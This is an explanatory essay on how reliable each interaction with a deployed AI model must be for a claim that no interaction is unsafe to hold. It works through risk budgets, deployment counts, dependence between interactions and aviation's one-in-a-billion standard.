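# How reliable each interaction must be for every interaction with a deployed AI model to be safe

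## What it means to claim that every interaction is safe

A universal safety claim is the claim that no interaction in a given set contains an unsafe event. The set might be every conversation with one deployed AI model in a year. An interaction is one unit of use, which may be a reply, a conversation, or a run of an agent (a model that works through a task over many steps). An unsafe event must be defined precisely enough that each interaction either contains one or does not. One developer may define it as the model giving working instructions for a chemical weapon, and another as an agent deleting a customer's files without permission.

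Engineers made claims like this long before chatbots existed, especially about aircraft. The problem arises in AI because of scale, since a model can answer safely throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to forecast such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A promise that every interaction will be safe would rule them out, which a low failure percentage does not. But nobody can inspect a year's interactions in advance, so anyone who makes that promise beforehand has to attach a probability to it.

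The deployment size, N, is the number of interactions the claim covers. The failure rate, p, is the probability that a single interaction contains the unsafe event. The risk budget, δ (delta), is the largest acceptable probability that at least one of the N interactions contains it. If N is a billion and δ is 5%, the claim is that there is at least a 95% chance that none of the billion interactions contains the unsafe event.

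### Three claims about one model

A developer of that model could claim that its failure rate is below one in a million, that it will cause at most three unsafe events, or that it will cause none.

Most published safety results are rates. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, found that seven leading models gave unacceptable responses to between 2.3% (Claude Fable 5) and 58.0% (GPT-5.4) of its prompts. These figures are not estimates of the rate in deployment, because ordinary users send a different mix of prompts. An average can also hide large differences between prompts. On three of the prompts, all seven models failed at least two of three attempts, so a user who sends one of those to Claude Fable 5 faces a risk far above 2.3%.

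*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of interactions to predict how many failures will occur. A developer's claim of one unsafe event per million interactions can be accurate, and a billion interactions will still produce a thousand unsafe events on average. The same study found that the predicted number depends heavily on what counts as a failure. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its responses and Gemma almost never did, so counting gibberish as a failure adds 61 million predicted incidents per billion queries for GPT-OSS and almost none for Gemma.

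A cap on the number of unsafe events also needs a probability, because the actual number varies around the average. Suppose p is one in a billion, so that the billion interactions produce one unsafe event on average. If the interactions are independent (a term explained below), the chance of no unsafe event is about 37%, and the chance of at most three is about 98%. The developer could reasonably promise at most three unsafe events but would be foolish to promise none. To reduce the chance of any unsafe event to 5%, p would have to be about one in twenty billion.

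One unsafe event refutes the claim of "none", though it is consistent with a claim of "at most three" or a rate of one in a million. No set of passed tests can prove the claim of "none", because the next user may write something that no tester wrote. Models also usually draw their replies partly at random, so even a prompt that passed yesterday can fail today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that finding no risks through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, does not imply that the risks are low.

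This asymmetry between failures and clean results applies to the universal claim, not to testing in general. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the evidence from a clean result on 520 prompts with the evidence from a single harmful output among the 520, when the question is whether the model's harm rate is a given figure or half that. If the figure is 1%, the clean result is stronger evidence by a factor of 1.4. The single harmful output then also favors the lower rate, because a rate of 1% predicts about five. If the figure is one in 100,000, the single harmful output provides about 266 times as much evidence as the clean result. If the question is whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, one reproduced failure nearly settles it, while a clean result on any number of prompts provides almost no evidence.

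The claim that none of a billion interactions will be unsafe is weaker than the claim that the model is perfect. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) calls software perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long people use it. According to *Explaining Certification*, also by Rushby, "No amount of failure-free operation can confirm perfection". A universal safety claim covers only a finite number of interactions, N, so it can be true of a flawed model if nobody happens to hit the flaw. Someone who checked every interaction could determine after the year was over whether the claim had been true, but beforehand we can only give the probability that it will be.

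### Independence and conditional probability

Probability applies to software failures even though software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, grant that in one sense a program is simply correct or incorrect from the start, but they argue that inputs arrive unpredictably and some of them hit a fault. If every input has the same probability p of hitting a fault, each one is safe with probability 1 − p. The chance that all N are safe is the product of N factors of 1 − p, or (1 − p)^N. When p is tiny and N is large, this is very nearly e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718 and Np is the average number of failures. With an average of one failure, it is e^(−1), the 37% above.

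Multiplying in this way assumes that the interactions are independent, meaning that learning how one went doesn't change the probability for any other. We can check this with conditional probabilities, which give the probability of one event given that another has happened.

*TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in 4,000 three-turn conversations about self-treatment. At the second turn, 2,521 responses (63%) were unsafe. The rate was 53.7% (1,565 of 2,915) when the first response was safe and 88% (956 of 1,085) when it was not fully safe. If the turns were independent, these three percentages would be about equal. Part of the gap may come from pooling strong and weak models, since a bad first response makes it more likely that a weak model is answering. Either way, if each turn counts as a separate interaction, multiplying the turns' individual chances of being safe won't give the chance that they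 are all safe.

### Two probabilities behind "95% confident"

The calculations so far treat p as known. In practice a developer has to estimate it, which adds uncertainty about p itself to the uncertainty about whether an unsafe interaction will occur. "We are 95% confident that no interaction will be unsafe" could refer to either kind of uncertainty.

One reading concerns the probability of an unsafe event at a given failure rate, which the risk budget δ limits. The other concerns how well anyone knows the failure rate. This is usually expressed with the confidence level, 1 − α (alpha), which is how often the statistical method gives a true bound on the failure rate. With α at 5%, a team that applied the method to a long series of test runs would get a false bound in at most one run in twenty.

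The bound for this particular model is either true or false, so the confidence level describes the method and not the model. Miller (1988), in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, makes this distinction between "process" and "product", and remarks that it "sounds rather strange" to be 99% confident of having a good piece of software.

More testing can reduce uncertainty about p, the probability that an interaction is unsafe, but not the uncertainty about whether an unsafe event will occur at a given p. If p is one in a billion, the chance of at least one unsafe event in a billion interactions is 63%, however precisely the developer knows p. The developer can lower that chance only by making the model safer or reducing its use.

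Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that a claim that a system's failure probability is below some tiny figure should come with a stated confidence, because no one can be certain it is true. They complain that safety standards that link good engineering practice directly to a failure rate confuse the claim with the confidence in it.

A Bayesian analysis can combine the rate of unsafe events, p, and the assessor's doubt about that rate into one number. The assessor assigns probabilities to the possible values of p, calculates the chance of an unsafe event at each value, and averages those chances, weighted by the assigned probabilities. The result is called a predictive probability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer it to a confidence bound because it is the probability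 of the event itself, while a confidence bound concerns only a parameter. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give the example of a 90% probability that a fleet of cars will have no accident due to its self-driving functions over the next year.

Suppose an assessor believes with 95% probability that a model's failure rate is low enough to meet a 5% risk budget. What is the overall chance of an unsafe event? In the worst case the rate sits right at the limit whenever the assessor is correct, and failure is certain whenever the assessor is wrong. The chance is then 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1, or 9.75%. So two separate allowances of 5% can add up to nearly 10%. (The sum needs a 95% *belief* about this model. A 95% confidence level will not do in its place without further assumptions.)

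Calculating the chance of no failure from an average failure rate gives a different answer, sometimes a very different one, from calculating it for each possible rate and then averaging the results. Miller imagines a program that is perfect with probability 0.99 and otherwise fails once per million units of operation. Its average failure rate is 10⁻⁸, which means one failure on average over a hundred million units, and Miller's table gives the chance of no failure as 0.368. But neither possible program has that average rate. Over a hundred million units, the program either never fails or fails about a hundred times, so the chance of no failure is 99%. Miller also doubts that the average matters much here. If failures are independent at each possible rate, using the average never makes a clean record look more likely than it is.

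No calculation determines what δ and α should be, so someone has to choose them. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability for an AI system as a value judgment, and that statistical testing then verify whether the system meets it. (Their δ is a tolerated failure rate, unlike the δ here.) Aviation has numerical limits on acceptable risk, but by their account no major framework for governing AI does, including the EU AI Act.

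### How aviation put a number on "never"

Rushby suggests that a layman asked what aircraft certification should guarantee would probably answer that "no aircraft should suffer an accident due to a design flaw". The American rule comes close to this for the worst cases. It requires catastrophic failure conditions, those that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that an extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. That is very nearly a universal safety claim, where N is the entire fleet's flying hours. The corresponding average probability per flight hour is on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less.

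The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authorities worked from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, allowing 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

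A 1982 book by Lloyd and Tye calculated how close a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes to "never". The book is quoted in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a system-safety mailing list. Lloyd and Tye wrote that the intention was that catastrophic effects "should virtually never occur in the whole fleet life". They took a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, which makes about ten million hours in 33 years. If all hundred conditions were at their limit, one catastrophe might occur in that time. But an average of one means a 63% chance of at least one, which is too high to fit "virtually never" well. For any single condition, the chance is about 1%.

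Littlewood and Strigini give the sum for a bigger fleet. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, they report, there is a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure will occur among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They do not state the flying hours, but Miller, whom they cite, does:

- Thirty years is roughly 10,000 days, and an aircraft flies at most 10 hours a day, so each one accumulates at most 100,000 hours.
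- A thousand aircraft accumulate at most 100 million hours, or 10⁸.
- Multiplying 10⁸ hours by 10⁻⁹ failures per hour gives an average of 0.1 failures.
- The chance of none is e^(−0.1), about 0.905, which leaves about 0.095 for at least one.

Littlewood and Strigini do not find the requirement unreasonably strict, because the system is likely to be one of many on the aircraft. If a hundred failure conditions were each at the limit, we would expect ten catastrophic failures in the same fleet.

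Rushby notes that recent aircraft types have fleets of thousands, which fly more hours and stay in service longer than the old calculations assumed. The FAA confirms that its values have not changed since Concorde. Rushby supposes that the Airbus A320 family may fly another billion hours. Over that time, a condition with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has a 63% chance of occurring at least once. The same rate now gives much weaker assurance that the condition will never occur in a fleet's lifetime, because N, the number of flight hours, has grown.

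The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, and it does not consider a calculated 10⁻⁹ enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. Bishop and colleagues point out that for design faults, including software faults, Western regulators ask for evidence of good engineering practice rather than a statistical demonstration. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accordingly describes 10⁻⁹ as a target for the assurance argument, not a measured achievement.

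Developers of the most capable AI models mostly have no target of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts them with aviation and with the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable. AI developers instead tend to use capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards, as a stand-in for risk. *Epistemic Norms* questions whether alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended, could do calculations against a number like aviation's, because the field has no record of past accident rates, the systems keep changing, and nobody can list all the ways they might fail. These are serious obstacles to showing that a model meets a required rate, but much less so to calculating that rate, which requires only a risk budget, a count of interactions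 and an assumption about how those interactions depend on one another.

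## Count the interactions and work out the permitted failure rate

The permitted failure rate is very nearly the risk budget divided by the number of interactions. Before dividing, a developer has to choose a unit to count, define the unsafe event, set a period, and decide whether the claim covers all use or only the interactions in which the event could happen. These choices can change the permitted rate by several powers of ten for the same model, so a rate of "one in twenty billion" means little until the reader knows what the developer chose.

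### Replies, conversations and agent runs

Suppose the billion interactions in the running example are replies, grouped into 200 million conversations of five replies each. If replies fail independently with probability p, a conversation contains a failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5, which is about 5p when p is tiny. Counting conversations instead of replies therefore divides N by five and multiplies the failure probability per interaction by about five. The permitted rate changes from about one in twenty billion replies to about one in four billion conversations, and the chance of an unsafe event over the year stays at 5%.

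The total risk is the same whether we count replies or conversations, because a year without an unsafe reply is also a year without a conversation that contains one. This remains true when the replies in a conversation depend on one another, as they did in the medical conversations of *TAF-MED*. Dependence changes only the factor of five, because fewer conversations contain an unsafe reply if those replies bunch together. This is a reason to prefer the conversation as the unit, since multiplying probabilities across conversations does not require the replies inside them to be independent.

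Mixing units causes mistakes. Testers often send single prompts, so they measure a failure rate per reply. If a colleague then multiplies that rate by the number of conversations, and conversations average five replies each, the forecast will be a fifth of what it should be.

Agents make the choice harder, because one run can last minutes or days. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. At that ratio, an organisation of 1,000 people would use 775,000 agent-workdays in 250 working days. A 5% risk budget then permits an unsafe event in about one agent-workday in 15 million. If an agent takes 1,000 actions per workday, that is about one unsafe action in 15 billion, which is close to the earlier figure of one in twenty billion.

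Developers could also count tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*, OpenAI said in July 2026 that agentic work through its coding agent, Codex, accounted for 99.8% of weekly output tokens across the company. Ordinary chat there would contribute almost nothing to a count by tokens, although a chat about chemical weapons can go wrong within a few hundred tokens. Tokens are also a poor unit because nobody can judge whether a single word fragment is unsafe.

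### The event, the period and the relevant interactions

The definition of the unsafe event has to include a level of severity. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separately measure how often an agent breaks its constraints and how much harm the violations do. They give each violation a severity weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, multiply the violation rate by the average weight, and subtract the result from 1 to get a safety score. An agent that commits the least severe violations in 4% of its tasks and one that commits the most severe in 1% therefore both score 0.99. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averages can hide rare disasters.

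A claim that every interaction is safe cannot use an average severity, because each interaction either contains the unsafe event or does not. The developer has to set a severity threshold, perhaps at deleting data that no backup can restore, and make a separate claim about anything less serious. For a given δ and N, the threshold does not change the permitted failure rate, but it does affect how often the model fails and how large a δ people will accept.

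The period matters because the same risk limit permits a higher failure rate when it applies to a day than when it applies to a year. A billion interactions a year is about 2.7 million a day, so a developer who allows a 5% risk *each day* can accept a failure rate of one in 53 million. Over a year, an unsafe event is then practically certain, because the chance of avoiding one is 0.95^365, or less than one in a hundred million. To keep the risk for the whole year at 5%, the developer would have to limit each day's risk to about 0.014%.

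A safety claim about one model also covers less than a claim about the product built on it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) notes that ChatGPT has run on a series of models since its launch, and that OpenAI occasionally updates a model's weights and standing instructions. If ten successive models each just meet a 5% budget, the chance that at least one produces an unsafe event is about 40%. Users who hear that "the assistant" is safe probably expect that to hold across releases.

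Some unsafe events can happen only in certain kinds of interaction. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia use, which includes making and analysing images, accounts for 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide. Suppose the unsafe event is a fake intimate image of a real person, and that the same share applies to the running example. Only 78 million of the billion interactions could contain the event, so the permitted failure rate for those interactions rises from one in 19.5 billion to one in 1.5 billion. The model is no safer, and the total risk is still 5%.

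Leaving interactions out of the count is legitimate only if the event cannot happen in them, because even a very small chance matters at this scale. If each of the other 922 million interactions had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing such an image, through some route that the developer had overlooked, there would be a 60% chance that at least one of them did.

### How much use large assistants get

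In the best official count of ChatGPT messages, Chatterji and colleagues report an average of 2.627 billion a day in the week to 26 June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. That is about 960 billion messages a year, or nearly 10¹². At that rate, ChatGPT would reach the running example's one billion interactions in about nine hours. The count covers only consumer plans, so it leaves out business, enterprise and education accounts.

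More recent announcements mostly give numbers of users. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, up from the billion it had announced in July. In July 2025, 700 million people sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If 1.2 billion people now send messages at the same rate, N is roughly 1.6 trillion a year.

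That estimate could easily be too low, because people use the product more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) examined a 0.1% sample of users who had created accounts between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, they were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start. So N can grow even when the number of users does not.

Google's figures also show why user counts are a poor substitute for interaction counts. Google (2025) reported that queries to its Gemini app had tripled in a single quarter. The app's monthly users grew by less than half over a much longer period, from 650 million in that report to 950 million in Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

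Agent use is growing faster still. Codex had just over 2 million weekly users when OpenAI described its progress earlier in 2026. By July, OpenAI counted 10 million users for Codex and the newly launched ChatGPT Work together, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). Sina reports that the two products had more than 35 million by the end of September. An estimate of a year's agent runs based on the July number would have been too low by a factor of more than three within about ten weeks.

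Software that calls a model directly, without a chat window, adds many more interactions. OpenAI says it processes more than 15 billion tokens a minute this way. If an average call used 2,000 tokens (a guess to show the conversion), that would be nearly four trillion calls a year, more than double the estimate for chat.

Anyone who takes N from published data should check what the publisher left out. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated account of what people do with ChatGPT, excludes enterprise and Codex use. It would suit a claim about individual chat accounts, but N for all use of the model would need to come from the developer's own logs.

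### From the risk budget to the permitted rate

If the N interactions are independent and all have the same failure rate p, the chance of at least one unsafe event is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The claim requires this to be at most δ, so (1 − p)^N must be at least 1 − δ. Taking the Nth root of both sides and rearranging gives p ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N).

For large N, the right-hand side is almost exactly −ln(1 − δ)/N, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is 0.0513/N when δ is 5% and 0.01005/N when δ is 1%. When δ is small, we can simply use δ/N. This is slightly below the exact limit, by 2.5% when δ is 5%, so the permitted rate is never too high.

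In the running example, N is 10⁹ and δ is 5%, so p can be at most 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹, or one unsafe event in 19.5 billion interactions. Computing p with the logarithm is also less prone to rounding error. When N is 10¹², a calculator that keeps twelve digits rounds 0.95^(1/N) to exactly 1, which gives a permitted rate of zero.

Engineers often express reliability in nines, so 99.99% is four nines. The table uses fractional nines, in which a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ is 4.0 nines and a rate of 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ is 4.3.

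| Interactions (N) | Permitted p, 5% budget | One failure in | Nines | Permitted p, 1% budget | One failure in | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 19,500 | 4.3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,500 | 5.0 |
| 10⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 19.5 million | 7.3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.5 million | 8.0 |
| 10⁹ | 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 19.5 billion | 10.3 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 99.5 billion | 11.0 |
| 10¹² | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 19.5 trillion | 13.3 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 99.5 trillion | 14.0 |

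Each tenfold increase in the number of interactions requires one more nine of reliability. Choosing a budget δ of 1% instead of 5% matters much less, because it adds only 0.7 of a nine, while going from a pilot with a thousand interactions to a product with a billion adds six.

The formula can also give the largest N allowed by a known failure rate p. To keep the chance of any failure within 5%, N can be at most about 0.0513/p. A model that fails once in a million interactions can therefore have about 51,000 interactions. At one failure in a billion, the limit is about 51 million, which consumer ChatGPT traffic at its June 2025 level would have reached in 28 minutes. Aviation also uses one in a billion for a catastrophic condition, but applies it per flight hour.

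### One expected failure is not a certain failure

People sometimes mistake Np, the average number of unsafe events, for the probability of at least one. In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) imagine a million queries a day, each with a probability of at least one in a million of producing a harmful output. They correctly conclude that the model would produce at least one harmful output a day on average, but the formula they give is 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≈ nε = 1, where n and ε are N and p here. The left-hand side is the probability of at least one harmful output that day. If each query's probability is exactly one in a million, this is 63%, and about 134 days a year would pass without a harmful output.

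The approximation they use is fine when Np is small: an average of 0.01 unsafe events means a 1.0% chance of at least one. For larger averages the two numbers separate. An average of 3 means a 95% chance, and with ten million queries a day the footnote's formula would give a "probability" of 10. (The slip does no damage to the rest of the paper, which is about estimating the failure probability of a single query.)

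The confusion is more serious when someone is setting a requirement. A developer who aims for just under one expected failure in a billion interactions allows a failure rate nearly twenty times too high for a 5% budget. In the running example, the permitted average is 0.051 unsafe events per deployment, or about one expected event across twenty such deployments.

### Use that grows or never ends

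So far N has been a fixed number, but many developers have no plan to stop deploying their models, and some would like to say that their model will *never* do a certain thing. They can't correctly say this if the failure rate p is constant and above zero. However small p is, the probability of having no failures, (1 − p)^N, falls towards zero as N grows, so an unsafe event will eventually happen.

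A model used indefinitely can have a positive chance of never failing only if its interactions become safer quickly enough over time. Let S be the sum of the failure probabilities of all current and future interactions. If the interactions are independent, the chance that none ever fails is at most e^(−S), because 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p) for any failure probability p. That chance is zero if S is infinite and above zero if S is finite, provided that no single interaction is certain to fail. The chance of at least one failure is never more than S, so a developer who keeps S to 5% has at least a 95% chance of never seeing an unsafe event.

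An easy way to keep the total below 5%, however many years follow, is to halve the budget every year, starting with 2.5% for the first year and 1.25% for the second. If use also doubles every year, the permitted failure rate has to fall to a quarter of its previous value each year, because it is roughly the year's budget divided by the year's interactions.

| Year | Interactions | Risk budget for the year | Permitted p |
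|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 2.5% | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2 | 2 billion | 1.25% | 6.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 3 | 4 billion | 0.625% | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 5 | 16 billion | 0.156% | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10 | 512 billion | 0.0049% | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

By the tenth year, the permitted failure rate per interaction is about 260,000 times lower than in the first. This assumes that the number of interactions doubles each year, which is modest. ChatGPT's consumer messages grew 5.8-fold in the year to June 2025, and at that pace the permitted rate would have to fall nearly twelvefold a year.

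If the budget stayed at 5% every year, the permitted rate would only have to halve each year as use doubled, but the chance of at least one unsafe event would reach 40% after ten years and keep rising. A budget that shrinks slowly can fail in theory and still be good enough in practice, because what matters to anyone alive is the sum over the years they care about. For example, the budget could be 5% in the first year, 5%/2 in the second, 5%/3 in the third and so on. Those fractions add up to infinity, so an unsafe event is certain eventually, but the chance of one is 23% over the first hundred years and takes more than half a million years to reach 50%.

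This suggests replacing "never" with a long but finite period. Over ten years of annual doubling, the model in the table would handle about a trillion interactions, so a 5% risk budget for the decade permits a constant failure rate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁴. That is about 500 times stricter than the table requires in the first year and about 500 times looser than it requires in the tenth. Under a constant rate, half of the decade's risk falls in the last year, because half of the use does, whereas the halving scheme puts half of the risk in the first year. The halving scheme suits a developer who cannot meet a very strict rate today and is confident of large improvements later, but the developer would need evidence for that confidence.

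### Splitting one budget

Most developers want to rule out several kinds of harm. The chance that at least one of them happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, since the sum counts any overlap more than once. So a developer can divide the 5% among the harms in any proportions, and if each harm stays within its share, the total chance of harm stays within 5%, even if the harms tend to occur together.

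Suppose 50 million of the billion interactions are agent runs, and only those can delete a customer's files. One possible split gives 1% to chemical-weapon instructions, 3% to deleted files, and 1% to harms nobody has thought of yet.

| Unsafe event | Share of the budget | Interactions in which it could happen | Permitted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions for a chemical weapon | 1% | 1 billion | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |
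| Agent deletes files without permission | 3% | 50 million | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Harms not on the list | 1% | 1 billion | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The permitted rate for deleted files is about sixty times higher than the rate for weapon instructions, because its share of the budget is three times larger and is spread over a twentieth as many interactions. The British aviation authorities divided their limit equally among a hundred failure conditions, which is simple but has no special merit. A developer may sensibly give a larger share to a harm that is harder to prevent and a smaller share to one that would kill people. The last row of the table is the weakest because nobody can test for an event that hasn't been described, but leaving it out would mean assuming that the list is complete.

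A risk budget can also be divided among sources of risk. Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose *CENTRY*, a system for monitoring the risk of a deployed AI system, and add up separate budgets for the deployed system's datasets, hardware and models. They limit only the total, so one component may exceed its share if another stays far enough below its own. The same flexibility would be reasonable for harms if they were equally serious. However, Banerjee and Raju's budget cannot replace δ in the formula above, because they define risk as the expected *amount* of harm, not as a probability. They also acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell from a system's behaviour alone which component a risk came from. Dividing the budget by harm avoids that difficulty, because an investigator can see that files are missing without knowing whether the training data was the cause.

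The same addition works for periods. Suppose the 50 million agent runs are spread over a year, with quarterly use rising from 5 million runs in the first quarter to 24 million in the last. If the quarters share the 3% budget equally, the permitted rate falls from 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ in the first quarter to 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the last. If they share it in proportion to their runs, the rate is 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ throughout.

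The first quarter's 0.75% is used up even if no files are deleted, because the developer still took the risk. Moving it to the rest of the year would break the original promise of at most 3%. If the developer plans from the start to restore the full 3% after every clean first quarter, the chance of an unsafe event over the year is 0.75% plus 3% of the remaining 99.25%, or about 3.7%.

A regulator has to do the same calculation across companies. If twenty developers are each allowed a 5% chance of an unsafe event, and each uses the full allowance, the chance that at least one has an unsafe event is 64%, assuming their failures are independent. To keep the chance for the whole industry at 5%, the regulator would have to allow each developer about 0.26%, or give larger shares to the developers whose models people use most.

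## Allow for dependence between interactions

The limit of one unsafe event in 19.5 billion interactions assumes that interactions are independent, but they usually aren't. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that requests to one model can share a user, a cache or a route through the servers, so a single fault can affect many of them. A developer who knows nothing about these connections can still use almost the same limit.

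### Limits that hold under any dependence

The rule for splitting a budget among harms also works for interactions. The chance of at least one unsafe interaction is never more than the sum of each interaction's chance of being unsafe, even if the interactions depend on one another. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for making multi-turn conversations safer, uses this rule to put an upper limit on the chance that a conversation contains an unsafe reply.

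If all N of the separate chances equal p, the chance of any unsafe event is at most Np. It is also at least p, because any single interaction fails with that probability:

p ≤ chance of at least one unsafe event ≤ min(1, Np)

A failure rate of δ/N therefore always suffices, so the shortcut for independent interactions, 5.0 × 10⁻¹¹ in the running example, is safe under any dependence. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) gives the same rule for a model that has to recall m facts without a mistake. An error rate of ε/m for each fact keeps the chance of any mistake to at most ε, however the errors are related.

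The chance of an unsafe event reaches its upper limit, Np, when failures are mutually exclusive, meaning that at most one interaction can fail. Suppose an attacker plants a poisoned document that always makes the agent delete files, and exactly one of a billion agent runs will open it. Each run has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, but an unsafe event is certain. If the runs were independent with the same failure rate, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. The difference is much smaller when Np is small. If Np is 0.05, the chance is 5% with exclusive failures and 4.9% with independent ones.

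A developer who withdraws a model after its first unsafe event also makes failures mutually exclusive, since there can't be a second. This limits the damage but doesn't prevent the first event.

At the other extreme, all billion interactions fail together or none does. The chance of an unsafe event is then p, so p could be as high as 5%. Depending on how failures cluster, the highest failure rate per interaction that keeps that chance within 5% ranges from 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 5 × 10⁻². To justify a rate above the bottom of that range, a developer needs to know something about the dependence between interactions.

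### The chain rule

The product formula becomes exact under any dependence if we put different rates into it. Let h₁ be the probability that the first interaction is unsafe, h₂ the probability that the second is unsafe *given that the first was safe*, and so on, with each rate conditional on no earlier failure. Then the chance that all N are safe is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_N)

This is the chain rule of probability. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply it to an agent that is safe only if three successive layers of checks all succeed. Using it requires estimating how often each layer succeeds when the earlier ones have succeeded. The paper also gives a cruder bound that needs only each layer's overall success rate.

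In the medical conversations in *TAF-MED*, 26.4% of replies were unsafe at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. If the turns were independent, about 87% of conversations would contain an unsafe reply, but only 71.6% did.

Most of the error comes from the third turn. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 53.7% turned unsafe at the second turn. Of the 1,350 that did not, 224, or 16.6%, turned unsafe at the third. The overall third-turn rate is three times as high because it includes conversations that were already unsafe, and further unsafe replies in those conversations don't reduce the share that stays safe throughout. For the conversations that began safely, the conditional rates give (1 − 0.537) × (1 − 0.166), or 38.6%, which matches the share that never turned unsafe.

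### Positive dependence makes a clean record more likely

In *TAF-MED*, dependence between turns made a conversation more likely to contain no unsafe reply than it would have been if turns with the same failure rates were independent. This happens whenever a run of only safe interactions never raises the next interaction's risk above its overall rate. Every factor in the chain rule is then at least as large as under independence, so their product is too. The average number of failures stays the same, but they occur in fewer deployments, so more deployments have none.

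Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves this for failures that are "associated", which roughly means that more failures in one place never go with fewer elsewhere. Li tested a security agent that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. If each stage fails 5% of the time and the failures have a correlation of about 0.3, the average Li measured, the chance that at least one stage fails is 8.3%, compared with 9.75% if the failures were independent. The chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to 1.7%, so correlation makes it riskier to rely on one safeguard to catch what another misses.

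Even if every pair of interactions is positively correlated, the chance of any failure can be higher than under independence. Li constructs two cases with three steps, each of which fails half the time. Any two steps fail together 27% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected under independence. If the steps were independent, the chance of any failure would be 87.5%. In the first case, all three steps succeed 27% of the time and failures mostly come in twos, so the chance of any failure is 73%. In the second, exactly one step fails 69% of the time and all three fail 27% of the time, so the chance is 96%. A developer who measured only pairs could not tell these cases apart.

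*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which studies agents on long tasks, seems to contradict Li. It reports that reliability falls faster than linearly as tasks get longer, and infers that positive correlation between errors makes failure exponentially more likely than independence would. This can't be right at a fixed failure rate per step, because the chance of failing somewhere in T steps is at most T times that rate. A better explanation is that the failure rate rises during a task. Correlation caused by some tasks being harder than others would instead make the decline in reliability slow down as tasks get longer, because the tasks that get through the early steps without failure tend to be the easy ones.

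### Three ways for failures to cluster

Let M be the average number of unsafe events in deployments that have at least one. The average number over all deployments, Np, equals M times the chance of having any. So the chance of any is Np/M, and a risk budget of δ permits a failure rate of

p = δM/N

With a 5% budget and independent interactions, M is about 1.03. Anything that increases M raises the permitted rate by the same factor.

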